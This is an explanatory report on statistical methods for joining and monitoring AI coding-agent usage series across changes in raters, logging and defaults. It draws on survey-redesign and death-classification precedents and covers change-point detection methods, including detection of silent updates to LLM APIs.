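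Analysts can answer many of these questions from Claude Code's exported data if customers turn on the right options. freeCodeCamp's *Claude Code Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains that usage can be split by model and effort level. But Anthropic leaves the product version out of the exported metrics by default. Detailed traces, also off by default, record whether each model request ran at fast or normal speed. They also show how long the request, the tool's execution and the wait for permission each took. With these traces, an analyst could see directly that the 45-minute turn fell to 27 minutes because generation took 18 minutes less.

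Exact versions also make it possible to find users who haven't switched. Administrators can block a new model. According to Anthropic, a recent Claude Code update moved saved choices of Fable 5.1 to the general "fable" alias immediately on Pro and Max, but on Team and Enterprise only after the organisation allowed it. As a result, some users stay on the old model for a while after others get the new one.

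## Overlap periods and joining old and new series

During an overlap period, some users stay on an old version while others get the new one, so analysts can compare the two directly instead of guessing what the old version would have shown. If only the measurement is changing, a company can score the same sessions with both the old and new methods and doesn't need two groups of users. The comparison gives a conversion between the two scales, which analysts use to join, or splice, the two series.

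### Scoring the same sessions twice

Suppose a company wants to replace the rater model that labels whether sessions are autonomous. It has the old and new raters label the same random sample of sessions and measures the difference between the shares they label autonomous. It then converts the old series to the new scale and publishes the conversion with its uncertainty.

National statistical offices have the same problem whenever they redesign a survey. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) explains that the kind of overlap needed depends on what is changing. If only the processing changes, statisticians can run existing records through both the old and new processes. If the collection changes, as with a new questionnaire, they may have to collect data both ways at the same time. For a coding agent, a new rater or a new formula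 for turn duration is usually a change in processing. New logging code that records different events is a change in collection, so the old and new code have to run side by side.

In an invented example, two raters label the same 10,000 sessions.

| | New rater: autonomous | New rater: not autonomous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rater: autonomous | 27.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Old rater: not autonomous | 8.0% | 61.5% | 69.5% |
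| Total | 35.5% | 64.5% | 100% |

The new rater's share is 5.0 percentage points higher, which is the 8% that only the new rater marks minus the 3% that only the old one marks. If b and c are those two shares, written as fractions, and n is the number of sessions, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n] = √[(0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²) / 10,000] ≈ 0.0033, or 0.33 points

If each rater scored a separate sample of 10,000 sessions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.66 points. One sample might happen to contain more autonomous sessions, which would look like a difference between the raters. Having both raters score the same sessions removes this source of error. The 95% interval for the difference is 4.4 to 5.6 points with double scoring and 3.7 to 6.3 with separate samples. The company would need about 41,000 separate sessions for each rater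 to match the precision of double scoring.

The formula assumes that sessions are independent. If a few heavy users supply many of them, the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, and the company should estimate it by resampling whole users instead of single sessions.

The raters disagree on 11% of sessions, which is more than the five-point difference suggests. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since a rater model can label the same transcript differently on a second run. Running the old rater twice on part of the sample would show how much.

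### Three ways to convert a share

The example gives three possible conversions from the old scale to the new one:

- Additive: new = old + 5.0 points
- Ratio: new = old × 1.164
- Log-odds: log[new / (1 − new)] = log[old / (1 − old)] + 0.226

The odds of a share are the share divided by one minus the share. The old rater's odds are 0.305 / 0.695 = 0.439 and the new rater's are 0.550, so the log-odds conversion multiplies the odds by 1.254. All three conversions give the same result at 30.5%, where the company measured the gap, but different results at other shares.

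| Old share | Additive | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.0% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 30.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 60% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| 90% | 95.0% | 104.8% | 91.9% |
| 97% | 102.0% | 112.9% | 97.6% |

An additive conversion can push a share above 100%, or below zero in the other direction. For example, a new share of 3% would become −2% on the old scale. A ratio can't produce a negative share, but it can exceed 100% from a lower starting share than an additive conversion can. The log-odds conversion always stays between 0% and 100%, so it is a sensible default for a share that varies widely.

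It isn't always the most accurate choice, though. With constant error rates like those in the earlier two-rater example, the gap is exactly five points at every true share, so the additive conversion is correct. The old rater could never have reported 97%, because it would report only 90% even if every session were autonomous.

The company can test the conversions by splitting the overlap sample into groups with different shares of autonomous sessions. If the old rater marks 20% of newcomers' sessions as autonomous, the additive conversion predicts 25.0% for the new rater, the log-odds conversion 23.9% and the ratio conversion 23.3%. With 5,000 newcomer sessions, the standard error of the gap between the two raters' shares is a little under half a percentage point. That is small enough to distinguish the additive prediction from the ratio prediction, but probably not the ratio prediction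 from the log-odds prediction.

For turn duration, the right conversion depends on how the formula changed. Suppose a new formula adds one minute to every turn. A median of 45 seconds becomes 1 minute 45 seconds, a ratio of 2.33. Applying that ratio to a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes would give 105 minutes, but the correct figure is 46. A company that publishes several percentiles should therefore recalculate each one from the individual turns.

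### The parallel survey of 1992–1994

The Current Population Survey is a monthly survey of 60,000 households that provides the US unemployment rate. In January 1994, the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed the questionnaire and moved all interviews to computers. From July 1992 to December 1993, it ran a parallel survey of 12,000 households with the new method. The Bureau estimated from this overlap that the redesign would raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points, which it rounded to 0.5.

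That estimate was probably far too high. From January to May 1994, the two surveys swapped methods, so the CPS used the new one and the parallel survey used the old one. If the new method raised the unemployment rate, the parallel survey should now have shown a lower rate than the CPS, but it still showed a higher one (Polivka and Miller 1994, *The CPS After the Redesign*).

Polivka and Miller concluded that the parallel survey had an effect of its own, whichever method its interviewers used. They separated the two effects with a model that can be reduced to two equations, where m is the effect of the new method and s is the effect of being in the parallel survey:

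gap before January 1994 = s + m

gap from January 1994 = s − m

Each gap is the parallel survey's rate minus the CPS rate. The estimates were 0.41 points for s, which was statistically significant, and 0.079 points for m, which was not (standard error 0.076). These values imply a gap of about 0.49 points before the swap and 0.33 after it. Without the swap, nobody could have told how much of the first gap came from the new questionnaire.

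The two surveys used different sample designs and separate supervisors, which could explain differences in their results. In focus groups, supervisors said that CPS interviewers had larger caseloads, which left them less time to pursue households that hadn't responded. People may also behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

The separation depends on each method having the same effect before and after the swap. This is open to doubt, because 88% of the parallel survey's respondents in January 1994 had already answered the new questionnaire, which might have influenced their answers to the old one. But the gap between the surveys didn't shrink over the following months as those households left the sample. A separate estimate, based on employment data and unemployment insurance claims, also put the method's effect at about 0.08 points.

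A software company could easily repeat the original mistake by testing new logging code on its own staff or on volunteers who install early releases. If these people's turns are longer than other users', the company would wrongly attribute the difference to the code when it compared the two groups. It can avoid this by running both versions of the code on the same sessions. If that is impossible, it can assign the versions at random, or swap them between the groups partway through, as the US statisticians did.

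Although the overall effect was small, some figures within the survey changed a lot. The new method raised the unemployment rate of men aged 65 and over by an estimated 69%. It also halved the share of people outside the labor force who counted as discouraged workers, mainly because the definition became stricter. Similarly, a change of rater could leave the total in an autonomy series the same but make the figures for newcomers or for one type of task incomparable with earlier ones.

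Polivka and Miller published both additive and ratio factors and recommended ratios for comparisons over long periods, when the level of a series may have changed a lot. For men aged 65 and over, the additive factor is 1.93 percentage points. At the 1993 rate of 3.2%, the additive factor gives 5.1% and the ratio gives 5.4%, but at a hypothetical rate of 6% they would give 7.9% and 10.1%. Multiplying by the ratio also enlarges every rise and fall in the old series, whereas adding a constant leaves them unchanged.

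The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not change its published figures. The factors were for people who wanted to make their own historical comparisons.

### Rescoring archived transcripts

A company that has kept its old transcripts can have the new rater label them instead of waiting for new sessions. US health statisticians did something similar when the country moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999. In *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) reclassified 1,852,671 death records from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, under the new rules. For each cause of death, they divided the new count by the old one to get a comparability ratio.

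The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6982, with a standard error of 0.0018. Under the new rules, coders more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another condition on the death certificate, such as heart disease, and record that condition as the underlying cause. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, an apparent drop of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 64,144, which reduces the drop to 0.7%.

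The overlap has to use the final version of the new definition. The preliminary ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.8527, because the new rules no longer assumed that a vehicle accident on a road involved a motor vehicle. The United States then kept that assumption for its own data, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. If a company adjusts the rater's prompt after double scoring, even slightly, it should score the sample again.

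Some records may be missing from the archive or impossible to rescore. The software that Anderson and colleagues used rejected about 20% of the death records, and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time for publication. Anderson and colleagues thought serious bias was unlikely for most causes but withheld ratios for causes that the remaining records represented poorly.

Deletion could cause more bias with agent transcripts. Companies that forbid their suppliers to keep transcripts may also have stricter permission settings, so the surviving sessions could be more autonomous than average. If the supplier still has the old labels for the deleted sessions, it can correct part of this bias.

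Suppose the old rater marked 30.5% of all sessions as autonomous, but some sessions were later deleted and the figure is 40% among those that remain. In the double-scored example, the new rater marks as autonomous 90.2% of the sessions that the old rater called autonomous and 11.5% of the others. At those rates, it would mark 43.0% of the remaining sessions as autonomous. Applying the same rates to the original 30.5% and 69.5% gives a corrected estimate of 35.5% for all sessions. This correction works only if the new rater would have treated deleted sessions like remaining ones with the same old label.

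Privacy rules may also prevent a company from reading or reprocessing transcripts that it still holds. If its rules allow, the company can run both raters before the deletion date and keep only the labels. It can also ask some users for permission to keep their transcripts as a permanent reference set. Volunteers may not be typical users, but their sessions would let the company compare every future rater on the same material.

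Scoring recent sessions with the old rater requires the old model, its exact prompt and its settings. A company that loses access to the old model can still rescore old sessions with the new model, but only if it kept the transcripts.

Researchers can rerun old models when a test changes, but they cannot rerun last year's Claude Code sessions. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of human expert work, that the model would complete half the time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most tasks in the original test suite took people eight hours or less, so METR added longer ones. It then re-estimated earlier models on the enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, rather than multiplying their old scores by a conversion factor.

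A later correction shows why re-estimating can be better. In March 2026, METR removed a mistaken term from the formula it used to fit its curves. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026), so no single ratio could have corrected both groups.

### How long an overlap should last

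Large samples can make a short overlap look more reliable than it is. If the gap between two raters depends on the kind of session, it will vary with the day of the week. Anthropic reports that backend architecture and API debugging make up a smaller share of Claude Code tasks at weekends, and AI agent design, trading and games a larger share. Suppose the raters differ by 4 points on weekdays and 7 at weekends, with the same number of sessions every day. An overlap from Monday to Friday gives a gap of 4.0 points, a ten-day overlap that starts on a Saturday gives 5.2, and any whole number of weeks gives 4.9.

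Weeks also differ because of holidays, product launches or deadlines. If the true gap varies from week to week with a standard deviation of one point, 10,000 sessions from a single week give a total standard error of about 1.05 points. Spreading the same 10,000 sessions over four weeks reduces the error to 0.60 points. Collecting a million sessions in one week would still leave it at about one point.

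Statistics Netherlands allows a much longer overlap. *Monthly Labour Force Figures during the 2021 Redesign* (van den Brakel, 2022) reports that the agency ran the old and new versions of its Labour Force Survey side by side for six months in 2010, six in 2012 and nine in 2021. In the first two redesigns, it adjusted each month of overlap by that month's difference between the two versions, and later months by the average of the six differences. This produced a smooth transition, although each monthly difference includes some sampling noise.

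During the 2021 overlap, pandemic lockdowns stopped face-to-face interviews. To estimate how the missing interviews affected the results, the Dutch statisticians recalculated the results from 2012 up to the first lockdown without the face-to-face respondents. Similarly, if an outage removed desktop sessions from a company's logs during an overlap, the company could recalculate some normal weeks without desktop sessions to see how much the autonomy series moves.

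When only the rater changes, an overlap of four full weeks with no major holiday or launch should be enough for many products, and nine months is probably unnecessary. An overlap that begins with a big release should last longer, because the first people to update may not be typical and users take time to change how they work. In the Cursor study, developers took four to six weeks to move on to more complex tasks. A conversion between the old and new series based on the first two weeks would therefore come mostly from sessions in which people still used the new model like the old one.

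Even a long overlap measures the gap only for the tasks that people do at the time. Suppose the new rater scores short coding jobs 2 points higher than the old rater does, and long research jobs 12 points higher. If long jobs make up 30% of sessions during the overlap, the average gap is 5 points. If they made up 10% a year earlier, the gap would have been 3 points then. Adding 5 points to the old series therefore makes last year's figure 2 points too high and understates growth since then by 2 points.

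The Alzheimer's figures in the study of death records show how large this drift can be. The comparability ratio for 1996 was 1.55, mainly because the new classification moved deaths from "presenile dementia" into Alzheimer's disease. Over the next two years, presenile dementia deaths rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while Alzheimer's deaths under the old classification rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio was at least 1.69 by 1998 and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. The estimated drift by 1998 was nearly 20 times the 1996 ratio's published standard error of 0.007.

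One remedy is to convert each type of task separately and then combine the results using that month's mix of tasks. This helps only if the gap within each type stays stable. Another remedy is to repeat the overlap. After redesigning its crime survey in 2008, Statistics Netherlands kept interviewing about 6,000 people a year with the old design until 2012, alongside about 19,000 with the new one. A company with two raters could likewise score a few hundred sessions with both every week, which would reveal a drifting conversion before it distorted a year of data.

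### Holdback groups for changes in behavior

Scoring or logging the same sessions with both the old and new methods can't correct for a break caused by a change in behavior. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, old and new versions of the logging code would both have recorded the same rise in sessions without human approval, so comparing them would have shown no difference. To find the effect of the new default, analysts need to know what similar people would have done under the old one at the same time.

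A company can create an overlap period with a holdback group, randomly keeping some users on the old version and comparing them with everyone else. Smith et al. describe the sequence recommended for surveys. Statisticians first test the new method in a small experiment alongside the standard procedure. If that reveals no major change, they extend the new method to more of the sample, and finally to all but a small part, which stays on the old method.

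The Australian Bureau of Statistics phased in computer-assisted interviewing in its labor force survey, so the old and new methods overlapped. According to van den Brakel and colleagues, it first assigned 10% of interviewers to the new method at random, then raised the share to 40% in February 2004, 70% in June and 100% in August. Starting with a small share limited the damage if something went wrong, and increasing it made the estimate of the new method's effect more precise.

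For a product with many users, a small holdback can be enough. Suppose a company has 100,000 users and keeps 5% of them on the old default. If the auto-approve share has a standard deviation of 40 points across users, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.6 points. An even split would reduce it to about 0.25 points but keep ten times as many people on the old default.

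Users in the holdback group go without an improvement or, if the change is a safety feature, without its protection. Engineers have to maintain two versions, and support staff have to explain why colleagues see different menus. A holdback for a new model also requires computing capacity for the old one. These drawbacks encourage companies to end the test after a week or two, before users have fully adapted.

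Users in either group can also change modes. Suppose 70% of sessions in the new-default group run in auto mode, compared with 20% in the holdback, where people have to switch it on themselves. If 90% of auto mode sessions and 10% of Manual sessions count as auto-approved, the overall shares are 66% and 26%, so the new default has raised the share by 40 points. The company should calculate this difference using the groups users were originally assigned to, including users who switched modes, because those who choose auto mode differ from those who don't.

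Dividing the 40 points by the 50-point difference in auto mode use gives 80 points, which is the effect of auto mode in the sessions where the default decided the mode. This calculation assumes that the default affects approvals only through the choice of mode. The 40 points measure the change across the whole product.

Influence between users is harder to correct. Teammates share settings files and advice, so a programmer in the holdback may switch to auto mode because a colleague recommends it. If this raises auto mode use in the holdback from 20% to 30%, the holdback's auto-approve share rises to 34%, and the measured effect shrinks from 40 points to 32. Assigning whole companies instead of individuals prevents most of this, but 500 companies with 200 users each usually give a much less precise result than 100,000 individuals, because people in the same company tend to behave alike.

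The main series should still show the jump, because the change in behavior is real. The holdback lets the company add a second line that estimates what the share would have been under the old default. That line becomes less reliable once the holdback ends, because nobody can observe how behavior would have kept changing under the old default.

### Publishing a joined series

van den Brakel, Smith and Compton include practical steps to make sure that users of statistics are "not surprised by the changes" and can adjust their own systems. For an autonomy series, the simplest step is a break flag, a marker in both the chart and the downloadable data that gives the date and the reason. A footnote is easy to lose when someone copies the numbers into another chart.

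Each definition also needs a version number and a description, which should cover the rater model and its prompt, the products included, the sampling method and the treatment of waiting time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps versions 1.0 and 1.1 available together, with the raw data and a dated list of updates. The dates matter too, because METR made a correction in March 2026, after it had released version 1.1. Two people could therefore quote different "1.1" figures for the same model, depending on when they copied them.

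A published table for the invented product might look like this, with May as the overlap month:

| Month | Version 1 | Version 2 | Joined series | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 29.8% | – | 34.8% | Converted, +5.0 points |
| May | 30.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% | Overlap |
| June | – | 36.1% | 36.1% | New rater |

Readers can recover the original figures from this table and apply a different conversion. They also need the standard error of the conversion. With 10,000 sessions a month, the rise of 1.3 points from April to June has a standard error of 0.74 points, including 0.33 from the conversion, so it could easily be chance. Averaging more months on each side would reduce the sampling error but not the conversion error. The conversion error doesn't affect a comparison between March and April, because the same five points are added to both.

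Errors accumulate when a company joins several series in a row. After five changes of rater, each with an independent standard error of 0.33 points, a comparison between the first and last versions has a conversion error of about 0.74 points, not counting drift. Rescoring the original transcripts with the latest rater avoids this accumulated error, which is a strong reason to keep a reference set.

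It is sometimes better to keep the old and new series separate. If they differ by 2 points on one type of task and 12 on another, a company that doesn't know its past mix of tasks has no good way to convert the total. There is also no good way to convert it if the uncertainty of the conversion is larger than the trend readers care about. A conversion for the whole product may also be wrong for particular groups, such as newcomers or Enterprise customers. The CDC similarly warns that its comparability ratios may not suit figures for a single age group, race or sex.

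Splicing is also a mistake when the old and new series measure different things, such as sessions without any approval and sessions without human approval. A company could calculate a factor that links the two, but the joined line would have no consistent meaning, so the company should keep the series separate.

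## Detecting breaks at unknown dates

An analyst joining an old series to a new one needs to know when the old one ended, but companies don't announce every change. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially alters how a deployed AI system behaves for its users. A new safety classifier or routing policy counts, even if the model stays the same. Outsiders may have to infer the date of such a change from the autonomy series itself.

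### Testing a single date

An invented product has the following auto-approve shares over twelve weeks, in percent.

| Weeks | Auto-approve share | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 30, 31, 29, 30 | 30 |
| 5–8 | 36, 35, 37, 36 | 36 |
| 9–12 | 33, 32, 34, 33 | 33 |

The Chow test, which dates from 1960, checks for a break at a date chosen in advance. The analyst fits one average to the whole series, then separate averages before and after the date, and compares the squared errors. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives a formula equivalent to:

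F = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂) / k] / [SSE₂ / (n − 2k)]

SSE₁ is the sum of squared errors without a break, and SSE₂ is the sum with one. The number of weeks is n, and k is the number of coefficients that can change at the break. Here k is 1 because only the average can change.

The average over all twelve weeks is 33, which gives SSE₁ = 78. With a break after week 4, the two averages are 30 and 34.5 and the sum of squared errors falls to 24, so F = 54 / 2.4 = 22.5. In a stable series of this length with independent noise, F would exceed 4.96 only 5% of the time, so this is strong evidence of a break.

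The share clearly fell after week 8, but testing for a break there gives F = 0 because the first eight weeks and the last four both average 33. The earlier rise offsets the later fall, so a test at the right date can miss a real break.

The test can also give a significant result at the wrong date. Zivot simulated 200 observations with a jump halfway through. F was 377 at the true date, but also 13.0 at observation 50 and 11.2 at observation 150, both highly significant. An analyst who tests only the date of a model release could therefore get a significant result caused by a change in the default mode several weeks earlier.

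### Trying every date

If the date is unknown, the analyst can calculate F for every plausible date and take the largest value. Quandt proposed this in 1960, and Andrews published the critical values in 1993. They are higher than for a Chow test because a large F is more likely to occur by chance when many dates are tested. For one coefficient in a large sample, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to 8.85. With ten coefficients, the threshold for 10 × F rises from 18.3 to 27.03.

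An analyst who searched all the dates but kept the threshold of 3.84 would find a break in about 40% of stable series. The same problem affects anyone who notices a jump on a chart and then runs a Chow test at that date, because they have already searched by eye.

In the twelve-week example, the largest F is 22.5, after week 4, well above the published threshold of 8.85. But published thresholds are only a rough guide for short series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a seven-coefficient model of US GDP on about 50 years of quarterly data. The standard p-value was 0.008, but a p-value from simulations based on the data was 0.106, which isn't significant even at the 10% level.

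Andrews recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of dates, where one of the two averages depends on very few points. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, found that false alarms cluster near the ends of a series. The exclusion is sensible, but in a year of daily data it leaves out the latest 55 days, often the period a company most wants to check.

A search also exaggerates the size of the break. In one of Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations, where the chance of detection was about 50%, the estimated jump was 62% too large on average. Real jumps are more likely to pass the threshold when noise enlarges them, and the search then picks a date that makes the difference look big. When the chance of detection was over 97%, the estimate was only 6–7% too large.

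### Searching for several breaks

The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks:

1. Choose a minimum segment length, which determines the candidate dates. With a minimum of two weeks, the twelve-week series has nine possible single breaks and 28 possible pairs.
2. Fit an average to each possible segment and record its squared errors. For weeks 5–8, the average is 36 and the sum of squared errors is 2.
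3. For each number of breaks, find the dates with the smallest total error.
4. Choose the number of breaks with a penalty or a series of tests.

| Number of breaks | Best dates | Squared errors | With a penalty of 5 per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 78 | 78 |
| 1 | After week 4 | 24 | 29 |
| 2 | After weeks 4 and 8 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | After weeks 2, 4 and 8 (tied with two others) | 5 | 20 |

The penalty is necessary because an extra break almost always reduces the errors, even in pure noise. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) gives this penalty as the logarithm of the number of points for each extra parameter. Each break here adds two parameters, a date and an average, so with 12 points the penalty per break is 2 × ln 12, or about 5. This assumes a noise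 variance of 1; otherwise, the analyst first divides the squared errors by the variance. With this penalty, two breaks give the lowest total.

The alternative is to test for one break, split the series there and test each part again. The first split comes after week 4. Within weeks 5–12, a break after week 8 reduces the errors from 22 to 4, which gives F = 27, so the fall that the Chow test missed in the full series is now clear.

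Checking every combination of break dates quickly becomes impractical. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes a way to avoid this. If the last break comes after week 8, the best solution must include the best way to divide weeks 1–8, so a computer can solve that part once and reuse the answer. For a series of T points, the work grows at most with T², whatever the number of breaks.

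The minimum segment length affects which breaks the search finds. Estima, which makes econometrics software, warns that if a segment can be a single point, the BIC may keep falling as breaks are added, and the search then picks out outliers. A minimum of one or two weeks is a reasonable starting point for daily autonomy data, although it will miss a change that the agent's developer reverses after three days.

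Killick and colleagues' PELT method speeds up the search and still finds the exact optimum, because it drops only options that can no longer be the best. By week 8 of the example, the best division has a total of 9, made up of squared errors of 4 and one penalty of 5. A single segment for all eight weeks has a total of 76. Later data can't close a gap larger than the penalty, so PELT drops any segment that starts in week 1 and continues past week 8.

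If breaks keep occurring as the series gets longer, PELT's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. This speed isn't necessary for a year of daily data, but a year of hourly data has 8,760 points and over 38 million possible segments.

However, an exact optimum can be misleading if the assumptions about noise are wrong. *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) includes a simulation with 500 points, two real breaks and noise whose properties change over time. In this simulation, PELT returned 118 breaks on average.

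### Monitoring as data arrive

The methods above work on a finished series. A company that wants to catch a break within days needs a rule that it can apply to each new value. CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far the values exceed their usual level:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − μ − a)

Here x_t is the new value, μ is the usual level and a is an allowance for noise. Suppose the company sets μ to 30 and a to 1, and sets an alarm for when the total exceeds 5. In the twelve-week series, the total stays at 0 through week 4. It rises to 5 in week 5 and then to 9 in week 6, which sets off the alarm. A lasting rise of two points would add only about 1 a week and take about six weeks to detect. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

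A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), the usual ways of setting the threshold require the analyst to know the distribution of the data before the change, or to assume a simple form for it. Newer methods called e-detectors avoid this. With these methods, a threshold of 1/α guarantees an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm. For daily data, a threshold of 365 therefore gives an average of at least a year before a false alarm.

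*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that tracks the probability of each possible time since the last break, rather than raising an alarm. With each new value, that time either grows by one step or, if there is a break, drops to zero.

In a variation of the example, the first four weeks are the same, but the next three values are all 33, three points above normal. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, breaks occur once every 50 weeks on average, and before seeing the data, the analyst expects a new level to lie within about ten points of 30. The probability that a break has occurred since week 4 is 7% after the first 33, 41% after the second and 78% after the third, so a break is more likely than not only after three high values in a row.

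| Method | What the analyst must assume | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chow | A date chosen without looking at the data | Strength of evidence for a break at that date |
| Quandt–Andrews | One break, not too near either end | Evidence for a break somewhere, and its likeliest date |
| Bai–Perron | A minimum segment length | Number of breaks and their dates |
| PELT | A penalty per break and a model of the noise | Best set of dates for that penalty |
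| CUSUM | The usual level and a size of shift to look for | An alarm |
| Bayesian online detection | How often breaks occur, and unrelated levels before and after | Probability of each possible time since the last break |

In their basic forms, all six methods also treat the noise as independent from one period to the next.

### What makes autonomy series difficult

Daily autonomy figures are unlikely to be independent. The same people work on the same projects for days, so a high value today makes a high value tomorrow more likely. If ρ is the correlation between one day and the next, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, n days contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

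effective days = n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5, 60 days on each side of a break are equivalent to about 20 independent days per side. If the daily noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2²/20 + 2²/20) ≈ 0.63 points. A shift must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.8 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level. If the days were independent, a shift of 1.0 points would be enough.

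Those figures are for a known date. In a search over all dates, the higher threshold raises the required shift to about 2.4 points. Ignoring the correlation raises the false-alarm rate in this example from 5% to about 26%, even at a known date.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many observations. Detecting a shift of 0.9 points at a known date would take about 240 days of data on each side, and Claude Code has rarely gone that long without another change that could affect the series.

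The correlation is hard to estimate because an overlooked break can produce a long run of high values followed by a long run of low ones, which looks like correlation. In a series of annual rainfall ratios in *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021), the estimate was 0.55 when the calculation ignored three breaks and 0.27 when it allowed for them. In the example above, these values would give 18 and 34 effective days. Assuming a high correlation to be safe can make breaks harder to detect. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) reports that when the noise is independent, the chance of detecting a change falls steadily as the assumed correlation rises.

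Published charts are often smoothed, which adds correlation between neighboring values. In a seven-day rolling average like the one Anthropic uses for turn duration, neighboring values share six of their seven days, so their correlation is about 0.86 even if the daily figures are independent. Taking only one value per week from such a chart avoids this overlap.

Weekly cycles can also produce false breaks. If the auto-approve share is 30% on weekdays and 37% at weekends, a search that allows two-day segments may report a break every Friday and Sunday night. Weekly averages remove the cycle but make the date of a break less precise. Another option is to estimate the cycle, the correlation and the breaks together, as *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) does for seasonal cycles.

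Sampling noise in the daily figures shrinks as the user base grows. At an auto-approve share of 30%, sampling error alone is about 1.4 points with 1,000 sessions a day and 0.7 points with 4,000. A method that assumes constant noise will flag too many false breaks in the early data and miss too many real ones in the later data. Weighting each day by its number of sessions corrects for this change in sampling error.

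Growth and learning can also produce a steady trend, which a search for changes in the average will report as steps. The straight-line version of Anthropic's duration series climbs from 25 to 45 minutes over about 14 weeks. If we split 14 evenly rising weekly values in the middle and fit an average to each half, the F statistic is about 37, even though the line has no break. The analyst should include a slope in the model before looking for breaks.

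Extreme percentiles are a poor choice for daily monitoring because, at 10,000 turns a week, one person's overnight run can determine the day's 99.9th percentile. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found that noise with frequent extreme values increases false alarms, mostly near the ends of the series, and that requiring a minimum segment length reduces these false alarms.

It may be better to count the turns longer than a fixed length, such as 45 minutes. If these turns are rare, the test should use a model designed for counts. In one of Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations, the average count rose from 0.075 to 0.125 per period. A test based on the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, found the change in 50% of samples, compared with 20% for a test that transformed the counts and treated them as normally distributed.

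A staged rollout can produce a ramp in the data, and a search for a single break can date it to a day when nothing happened. In an example from Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, the slope changes at points 400 and 600, but a search for one change in slope places it at 500. Gradual changes also take longer to detect. In *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), a monitor for prediction models detected 96.2% of gradually expanding shifts, but with an average delay of 1,919 observations.

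Companies also rarely track just one series. Five measures for each of eight user groups make 40 series. If all 40 are stable and independent, testing each at the 5% level produces two false alarms on average and at least one 87% of the time. Testing each series at 0.125% (5% divided by 40) keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes small breaks harder to detect.

Running the same search on dates when nothing important happened is also useful. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) describes a test for breaks in the relationship between AI innovation and public response around four AI milestones in 2022, with the other eight months as placebos. The strongest break fell in a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th of 12.

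### Error rates on real AI systems

Recent research has applied these methods to the outputs and quality scores of AI models, which differ from autonomy series but share some of the difficulties. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints from 10 providers for over four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next and reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

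The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Because the threshold was strict, most of them are unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody outside the providers knows which ones were real. Two providers replied to questions but declined to give details. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

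Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms directly, using streams of 1,200 scored items. In some runs, the rater model changed after item 300. Li repeated each setup 60 times on two datasets, one of assistant responses (HelpSteer2) and one of summaries.

| Method | False alarms, no change | Found a real change of rater version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 5% test, repeated at every observation | 75% on HelpSteer2, 67% on summaries | 73% on HelpSteer2 |
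| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a calibrated threshold | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| Li's betting method | 3% on HelpSteer2 | 97% and 83% |

Li calls the repeated test the industry default. On HelpSteer2, it raised an alarm too early in 16 of the 60 streams that contained a change, so its detection rate means very little. The betting method builds up a stake by multiplying it when scores keep departing from their baseline. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches the alarm level stays below a chosen limit, here 10%, however often the company checks.

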